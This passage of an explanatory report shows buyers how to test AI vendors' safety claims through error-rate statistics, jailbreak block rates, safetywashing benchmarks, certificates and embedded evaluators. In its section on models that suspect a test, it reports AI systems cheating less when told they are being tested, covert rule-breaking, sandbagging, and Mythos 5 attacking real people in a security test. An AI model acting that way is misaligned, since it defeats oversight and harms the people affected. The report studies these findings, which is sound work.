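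Fentonmiller objected that the FTC had not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that it had ignored Supreme Court decisions on free speech. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". They urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal and focus on protecting consumers. The public comment period closed at the end of July.

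Like Ferguson's reasoning about IntelliVision, the proposal holds a company to meanings that it did not spell out. The case for doing so is weaker here because "helpful" is close to puffery, whereas IntelliVision's "zero gender or racial bias" is a specific promise that a test could contradict. The FTC would have to show that reasonable customers take "helpful" to mean that nobody has adjusted the answers for any other purpose.

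If the FTC adopted this theory, the theory could apply to some ordinary safety features. A vendor might tune its assistant to refuse certain questions about loans, or to give more cautious answers than the underlying model would. The vendor's obvious protection is to describe those changes to customers. A bank should want that description anyway, because it needs to know which customer questions the assistant will refuse.

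## Testing the numbers in a safety claim

Pieces and Workado each got into trouble over a precise figure they had published. The fictional vendor has published two such figures, and a buyer who has the vendor's test report can check most of what matters about them with a calculator.

### Fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 answers

Suppose the vendor checks n answers and finds no severe errors. The true rate of severe errors could still be above zero, so the buyer needs to know the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result.

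If each answer has a probability p of containing a severe error, the probability that it does not is 1 − p. If errors occur independently, the probability that all n answers are free of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make the clean result less than 5% likely. The highest value left is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

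p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Setting 3/n equal to 1 in 100,000 gives the 300,000 clean answers in the table of minimum proof. If the reviewers find any severe errors, the vendor needs a larger sample.

| Severe errors found | Answers needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

This test is hard to pass, even for good products. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5 severe errors per 100,000 answers, half the advertised limit, would average 1.5 such errors in 300,000 answers and have only a 22% chance of making none. Vendors whose claims are true will therefore often fail to prove them, which is another reason to keep "unsupported" separate from "false".

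If the true rate of severe errors were 1 in 100,000, as claimed, a trial of 3,000 answers would have only about a 3% chance of turning up any. A bank that finds one in such a trial has good reason to distrust the figure, but finding none would do almost nothing to confirm it.

The calculation assumes that the checked answers are a random sample of the answers customers will receive. A vendor that asks 3,000 questions 100 times each gets 300,000 answers, but they cover only 3,000 questions. If the assistant has the wrong late fee for one type of loan, it may give the wrong answer to every customer who asks. Repeating a test that leaves out that fee won't reveal the error.

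### What counts as severe, and who checks

The same answers can support or contradict the claim, depending on what "severe" means. Suppose reviewers read 300,000 answers about loans and count errors under three definitions.

| Definition of a severe error | Errors found | Rate per 100,000 | The vendor's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer that cost a customer more than $10,000 | 0 | Below 1, with 95% confidence | Supported |
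| A wrong interest rate, fee or deadline | 12 | 4 | Contradicted |
| Any false statement about the loan | 240 | 80 | Contradicted |

The count in the first row might be zero because nobody followed up with customers. A reviewer who reads only the answers can't tell what the customer did next. The vendor should also define "severe" before the review begins. Otherwise, somebody can look at the 12 wrong rates, fees and deadlines and decide that none was severe.

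The unit also affects how safe a product sounds. An error rate of 1 per 100,000 answers sounds ten times better than 1 per 10,000 conversations, but the two are about the same if a typical customer receives ten answers in a conversation.

Then there are the errors that the reviewers miss. If they notice only a share s of severe errors, a clean result limits the rate of noticeable errors, s × p, and the limit on the true rate becomes

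p ≈ 3/(s × n)

With reviewers who catch 80% of severe errors, the vendor needs 375,000 clean answers. With reviewers who catch half, it needs 600,000.

A vendor can estimate s by hiding known errors among the answers. If it plants 60 and the reviewers find 48, they catch about 80% of errors, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a similar check when it counted how often models cheated on its tests. It tested its monitor on examples of cheating that people had already identified, but still treated its counts as lower bounds because the monitor might miss some cases.

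Many vendors will want an AI model to do the checking, because people are expensive. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of this practice, argues that superficial changes can alter the verdicts of models that companies use to label content as safe or harmful, and that these models seem to rely on loose signs of safety, such as whether a request was refused. A checker with that weakness might pass a wrong answer about a loan because the answer sounded cautious. A checker built on the same model as the assistant could be worse, since it may treat the same false claims as true.

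### Blocks 99% of attacks

Suppose the vendor's report records 1,000 attempted attacks, of which 10 succeeded. The attack success rate is 1%, which matches the advertised 99%. Another 1,000 attempts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result, and a confidence interval shows how different the underlying rate could be. One good method for rare events is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

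Here p is the observed rate of 0.01, n is 1,000 and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the product might block from 98.2% to 99.5% of such attacks. A vendor that tried 100 attacks and saw one succeed could advertise the same 99%, but its interval would run from 0.2% to 5.4%.

If "blocks 99%" means "blocks at least 99%", 10 successful attempts out of 1,000 are too many to prove it. For 95% confidence, there could be at most 4. By the rule of three, about 300 attempts with no successes would also be enough.

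The interval accounts only for chance in sampling from one pool of attacks. If the 1,000 attempts were 20 basic attacks with 50 small variations each, the vendor has learned much less than the formula implies. The interval also doesn't account for differences between that pool and the attacks a bank will face.

### A hundred tries

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

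| Independent tries at 1% each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Real tries are not independent, so 63% is only a reference point. A filter that stops an attack once will probably stop it again. If 1% of attacks always work and the rest never do, someone who repeats one randomly chosen attack 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. Attackers who learn from each failure will do better than that, perhaps better than 63%. The vendor can lower their chance by suspending accounts after several suspicious requests. When an attack works, its inventor may share it, and many other people can then succeed with it.

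None of this changes the average number of successful attacks. If a bank's assistant receives 20,000 attack attempts a year and 1% succeed, the bank should expect about 200 successes a year, whether they are spread evenly or all happen in one week.

A vendor can also report how much effort an attack takes. AISI measured how long its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that this time rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found some way past the safety rules of every system they examined. If a bank uses the model, several hours of work may deter a bored customer but not a criminal who expects to steal money.

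### What the 99% leaves out

An assistant that refuses every request blocks 100% of attacks, so the buyer also needs to know how many honest requests an assistant blocks. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a year, of which 1,000 are attacks, and it blocks 99% of the attacks and 2% of the honest requests. It would block 990 attacks and 19,980 honest requests, or about 20 honest requests for every attack blocked. As with Evolv's scanners, the buyer needs both rates at the same setting.

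A test result can depend as much on the testers' effort as on the product. A vendor that tests its filter only against published attacks may have built it to catch exactly those. In a related case, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had once used to watch AI agents, and reported the results in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*. The monitor missed between 0.5% and 20.8% of harmful attempts, depending only on how hard the researchers had worked on the attempts.

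Results in English may not hold in other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of research on languages with little training text, describes several ways to transfer safe behaviour from languages where a model already has it. Researchers would have little need for these methods if the behaviour transferred by itself. A bank with customers who write in Tagalog or Somali should ask for a separate rate for each language, because an average over mostly English attempts would hide a weak result in another language.

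The assistant's tools affect how much harm a successful attack can do. An attack on an assistant that can only produce text results in a bad answer, while the same attack on one that can send emails or change account details could result in a fraudulent payment. If the vendor tested a version without tools, its 99% figure is a poor guide to the version with them.

The last missing figure is the version number. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models, using 56 attack techniques and 4.6 million queries. It finds that further training after the initial training may systematically weaken a model's safety, and so may distillation, which is training one model to imitate another, usually larger, model. Vendors do both to suit a customer or cut costs. The paper also traces some of the risk in commercial models to features of the interface that outside software uses to reach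 them. A rate the vendor measured in its own chat window may therefore not apply to a bank that connects its own software to the same model.

### When a capability gain passes for a safety gain

Some safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, mostly measure general ability, so a larger model will score higher on them even without any safety work. A vendor that cites a higher score on one of these benchmarks hasn't shown that its new model is safer than its old one.

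Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing*, devised a way to identify these benchmarks:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none would dominate because of its units.
2. They applied principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differ most. This sum, the first principal component, accounted for 70.8% of the variation. In other words, a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.
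3. They used each model's weighted sum as its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct scored 4.85, for example, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.
4. They gave the same models a safety benchmark and, where necessary, reversed the scores so that higher always meant safer.
5. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the safety scores. This compares the order of the models in the two lists. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

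If four models rank A, B, C, D on capability and A, B, D, C on safety, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.8. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so a safety benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 looks much like another capability benchmark.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
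|---|---|---|
| Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Answers that other AI models rate highly | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Stereotypes, when the question contains the answer | BBQ, disambiguated | 0.77 |
| Group differences in decisions such as loan approvals | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
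| Resisting attacks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Stereotypes, when the question leaves the answer open | BBQ, ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. The results were similar when Ren and colleagues replaced the capability score with the amount of computing used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 models. In the bottom rows, more capable models did worse because they agreed with users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

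The two BBQ rows show how easily a seller could choose the wrong evidence. In one version of the test, the question doesn't include enough information to answer it, so a model that names a member of some group reveals a stereotype. The other version supplies the missing information and mainly tests reading. The researchers criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a score from the second version as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had included that version only for comparison.

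A safety metric's formula can mix capability with safety. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, the score is the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Suppose model A is right 95% of the time but states 85% confidence, while model B is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence. A scores 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06, and B scores 0 + 0.24. A gets a much better score, although only B is well calibrated. Across the chat models, Brier results had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that uses only the gap.

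A bank may not care why its assistant improved. If a more capable model gets fewer loan terms wrong, customers are better off, and the vendor can truthfully advertise fewer errors. But the vendor misleads the bank if it calls the new model "safer" because of a TruthfulQA score and lets the bank assume that the model also resists attacks better. This is a case of substituted meaning, and the table suggests that the bank's assumption would be wrong.

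The method has weaknesses. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7, so the line between "low" and "high" is rough. Several of the models also come from the same families, which reduces the independent evidence. The companies that can afford the largest models may also spend the most on safety, so a benchmark that measures real safety work could still track capability.

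A low correlation doesn't guarantee quality either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that graded models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. Their broadest conclusion, that theoretical work on alignment is a counterproductive guide for research, goes beyond their data. The "alignment" benchmarks they tested mostly measure which answers people or other models prefer, and many alignment researchers mean something else by the word.

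The correlations also describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the researchers recommend measuring them again as training methods change. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* partly supports their result on attacks. Its three safest models include both the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, so size alone did not determine the ranking. But the paper attributes the top three models' success to their built-in reasoning, which is itself a capability, so safety and capability may be harder to separate in newer models.

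### The Safety Washing Index

*Safety Washing*, a paper presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, proposes a broader check. It uses "safety washing" to mean that current tests systematically overestimate the safety of language models. This differs from the definition used for marketing claims, since a test can overestimate safety even when no seller has misled anyone. The paper presents the term as new, although Scholl had proposed it in 2022.

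The paper separates two reasons why a model might behave worse in use than on a test. One is ordinary distribution shift, where real users ask different questions from those on the test. The other is "structural decoupling", a more systematic break between the score and the behaviour. The paper groups the ways this happens into five mechanisms and turns them into the Safety Washing Index, a list of audit criteria with four formal design requirements.

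For each mechanism, the paper draws on results that other researchers had already published. Those results are evidence that the problems exist, but they do not establish that the index measures them well. Before relying on an index score, a buyer should ask whether two auditors working separately would give the same product the same score, and whether products with better scores later caused fewer problems. TerraChoice's changing definitions show what can happen to an index without such checks.

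### Models that suspect a test

A score can also differ from ordinary behaviour because the model recognises the test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates advanced models, attributes this "evaluation awareness" to models' growing ability to reason about their own circumstances. If so, a more capable model may score better because it is better at spotting tests, which is another way for a capability gain to look like a safety gain.

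In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that help people monitor AI systems were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some were weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

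The 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered the possibility, not the share in which it behaved differently. A figure from Anthropic comes closer to the second. In 43% of audit transcripts, its auditors found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic had said little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

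Two experiments suggest the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

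In the second experiment, from 2025, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models. When they removed any recognition that the models were being tested, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding such recognition lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%, as *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* reports. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a count of how often models mention tests.

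On a set of tasks that peralice was helping to develop to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But when peralice looked more closely, Fable 5.2 seemed to lie, exaggerate and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. A vendor could have advertised the first result alone as a threefold improvement in honesty.

Even specialists with good access can disagree about what an improvement means. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI security test. Anthropic and AISI later tested it alongside other models, and both found it the most aggressive. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

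Bad test results should be discounted less than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A vendor should not dismiss a failed test by saying that its model knew nobody would get hurt.

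Tests of dangerous capabilities have a different weakness. A model that recognises such a test might deliberately underperform, and its low score would then understate what it can do. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* lists this behaviour, known as sandbagging, among the risks for policymakers.

AISI has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise. It adapted an open-source framework to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company, and found that models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often in the simulation than in the original framework. Such work should make pre-release test results more trustworthy, but models are also getting better at recognising tests.

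For a business buyer, the problem is most serious when a claim is about a model's conduct, such as whether it follows rules when unmonitored. It probably matters less for factual errors, because detecting a test doesn't supply a missing fact, such as a bank's late fee. Resistance to attack may fall in between. For claims about conduct, the buyer can ask the vendor to run the same test with and without obvious signs of testing and report both rates. A gap like the one between 7% and 34% would be a reason not to rely on the lower figure.

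The buyer can also ask for results from real use. Checking a random sample of answers that customers have received avoids artificial test questions, and the rule of three still applies. But a bank whose assistant gives 20,000 answers a year would take 15 years to collect the 300,000 needed to test the vendor's error claim. Fifteen banks of that size could collect that many in one year if they shared their results and the vendor did not replace the model in the meantime.

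## Checking certificates, audits and consultants' assurances

Few banks can check 300,000 answers themselves, so most buyers rely partly on assurances from someone else who has examined the vendor. The fictional vendor offers two, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and compliance with the EU AI Act. In a security questionnaire, it would probably also cite a SOC 2 report and "alignment" with the NIST framework.

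### What the badges attest

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires a company to adopt an AI policy, make particular people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems, and audit and improve its own procedures. An auditor checks that the company does these things. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a company with an inaccurate AI assistant can earn the certificate if it has recorded the inaccuracy and is managing it as its policy requires.

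In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems are supposed to control. Examining those systems still has some value. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself.

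In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses the controls that protect a service and its data, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the seller chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity". The term "processing integrity" could confuse a buyer of AI, because a system can process a question without a fault and still return a false answer. In a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

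A SOC 2 report contains accountants' opinion, not a certification, although sellers often write "SOC 2 certified". The opinion can be that some controls failed, and a seller with a bad report can still truthfully say that it has one. The report may also exclude the seller's suppliers, which accountants call the carve-out method. If another company's model generates the assistant's answers, the bank's questions might go to a company that the accountants never examined. Even an excellent SOC 2 report is evidence of data security, so a vendor that offers one when asked about wrong answers is substituting one meaning of "safe" for another.

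The claim "aligned with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" can describe very different amounts of checking. An employee may have compared the company's policies with the framework in an afternoon, or an outside assessor may have spent weeks on it, as with Workday's attestation. The framework is voluntary and NIST issues no certificate for it, so a vendor that calls itself "NIST certified" is claiming an endorsement NIST did not give. The buyer should ask for the comparison itself, which should list each part of the framework with the company's practice and any gaps.

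### Reading the vendor's certificate

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Certification bodies issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check whether those issuers are competent. A certificate from an unaccredited issuer isn't necessarily worthless, but no accreditation body has confirmed that the issuer is competent. A seal can also cost very little, as TerraChoice's $15 "certification" mark shows.

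Suppose the bank asks for the fictional vendor's certificate and supporting papers. These findings are invented:

| Check | What the bank finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and accreditation | A certification body in the accreditation body's public register, approved for ISO/IEC 42001 | The certificate is genuine |
| Certified entity | The vendor's parent company | The vendor must show that the certificate includes it |
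| Scope statement | "Development of document search software, Leeds office" | The assistant is a different product |
| Product version | None | Normal for this standard, which covers a company's procedures |
| Dates | Issued May 2025, expires May 2028 | Valid, but older than the assistant, which went on sale in 2026 |
| Exclusions | No controls on outside suppliers | A serious gap if another company supplies the model |
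| Who paid | The parent company | Also normal, and a reason to care about accreditation |
| Full report | The vendor offers a phone call instead | The bank can't see what the auditors criticised |

The certificate is genuine and in date, but it does not cover the assistant, so "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" is still coded as borrowed authority. The vendor could make the claim accurate by having the auditors extend the certificate's scope to include the assistant. A buyer with many certificates to check should read the scope statement first, since it takes a minute and would have settled this case. A separate document, the statement of applicability, lists the standard's controls and gives the company's reasons for leaving any out.

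Most of these checks also work for a SOC 2 report. If the period it covers ended several months ago, the seller may supply a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since. The seller writes that letter itself, so it is a new claim that the accountants have not tested.

### "Complies with the EU AI Act"

No general certificate of compliance with the EU AI Act exists. A company's duties depend on what the system is for and whether the company supplies it or uses it, so the bank has to begin with its own plans for the assistant.

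If the assistant only explains loan terms, the vendor's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, a duty that took effect on 2 August 2026. A conformity assessment is the Act's formal procedure for checking a system against its requirements, but the Act provides none for this kind of assistant. A badge implying that the assistant has passed one therefore misleadingly invokes the Act's authority.

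If the bank uses the assistant to judge whether people are creditworthy, the Act classes it as high-risk. The vendor would then need, among other things, a risk management system, technical documentation, arrangements for human oversight and a completed conformity assessment. For credit scoring, the vendor carries out that assessment itself. The resulting declaration has legal consequences if it is wrong, but it is not evidence of an outside inspection.

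The Act as passed applied most high-risk duties from August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Until a duty takes effect, a vendor that says it "complies" may mean that it already meets the duty, which is a good sign, or only that the duty isn't in force yet, which every competitor could also say. The vendor should give the date of its check and list the duties it checked.

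If the fictional vendor has checked only that its assistant is not a banned practice, its claim is overextended. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't substitute for the missing checks, even if it has the right scope. The Act presumes that a high-risk system meets a requirement if its maker follows certain European standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. The vendor also can't rely on the developer of the underlying model, which has separate duties.

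### Consultants as sellers

The vendor usually pays the consultant who assesses its AI. A "responsible AI assessment" may consist of interviews and a policy review, with no product testing. Maturity scores rate how developed a company's practices are, and averaging them can hide a serious weakness. A vendor that scores 5 out of 5 for policy, training, leadership and documentation, but 1 for testing, averages 4.2.

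Letters from paid red teams are better evidence because these teams have at least attacked the product to look for weaknesses. But the vendor decides which letters to show. If a product has a serious flaw and each red team independently has a 30% chance of missing it, a vendor that hires four teams has a 76% chance of getting at least one clean letter (1 − 0.7⁴). The buyer should ask how many tests the vendor commissioned in the past year and request all the results.

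HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, publicised an audit by the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing in January 2021. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and wrote in *Fast Company* that it examined one specific use and did not support the conclusion that all HireVue's assessments were unbiased. If Engler is right, an analyst would code HireVue's description of the audit as overextended, even though the auditor may have done careful work on the question it was asked.

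The conflict of interest is worse when one firm both advises and attests, because it is then assessing its own work. International rules forbid accredited certification bodies from offering consultancy on management systems. No comparable general rule stops a consultancy from designing a vendor's responsible AI programme and then awarding it a high score.

The best evidence of what such conflicts do comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment there with the state regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors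 were 80% less likely than auditors under the usual system to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditors. Smokestack readings are also easier to recheck than a judgment about an AI company's culture, so consultants may find it easier to give overly favorable assessments than the Gujarat auditors did.

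Anthropic has acknowledged a version of this problem. In September 2026 it announced that the consultancy Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although the announcement said that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

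A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what evaluators need, including independence, which means holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive the loss of one client, but it earns money by helping other businesses deploy AI and has built part of its own work around an Anthropic product. This conflict of interest, which both companies have made public, is not evidence that Accenture has softened a finding.

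### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given nonprofit evaluators access on terms that are in some respects stricter than those of an ordinary paid assessment. Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for two of them.

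| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training records and employees | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto it | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
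| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can disclose | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified | How redactions limited its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and the effect on its conclusions |

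Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI apart from computing and office space, but OpenAI had to approve Transluce's staff. The full, unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction on Apollo Research, which can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

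Of the other two assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this role looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed all four appointments but thought they fell short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

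Another critic, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also asked for time to fix what assessors find before they publish. That is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but readers of the report will need to know whether a result describes the model before or after the fix.

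### What METR could publish

The first big result from inside Anthropic shows both the value of this access and its limits. METR assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Its researchers interviewed employees about fifteen times and accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, although they would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

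METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, not just the narrow categories it had announced on 15 October. The work had begun two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference.

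A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined to provide the redacted material because it could help other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Outsiders therefore know that they have to trust METR's judgment on the main question.

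There is some reason to trust METR. It is funded by donors, has a conflict-of-interest policy, and has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private reports, which no outside reader could have done. In its public August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.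 The public wording was accurate if the estimate was right, but it omitted how close the estimate was to 2.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR is independent enough to check Anthropic. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but examiners have legal powers that a bank cannot revoke. METR's public disagreements are some evidence against bias, but they don't give it any power over Anthropic.

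A buyer who reads that "METR reviewed our risk report" needs to know which review the seller means. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, under terms that let the company veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but they had much less information than their colleagues inside the company.

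These evaluators mostly study whether advanced models could escape human control or speed up their own development, and none of them is testing the fictional vendor's assistant. If the vendor builds on an Anthropic model and advertises that "independent experts embedded at Anthropic" check its safety, it is using the credibility of people who have never seen its product.

### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using an inadequate audit to suggest that a system is safer, fairer or more lawful than anyone has shown. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022), a paper for the German Marshall Fund, argues that a poor audit can be worse than useless if it excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce. Goodman and Trehu recommend specifying who conducts an audit, what it covers, why it is being done and how. A certificate with the wrong scope fails on what it covers, and a maturity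 score often fails on how the assessment was done.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection to talk of "auditing" advanced AI. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, and AI companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that can be cleanly verified or refuted. She thinks outside evaluators are valuable but wants the evidence itself to be public, because the science is too young to rely on private judgment. Her objection applies less to a bank's purchase. A vendor's claim of "fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 answers" can be checked once somebody defines "severe", and an auditor could then report whether the vendor's evidence supports it.

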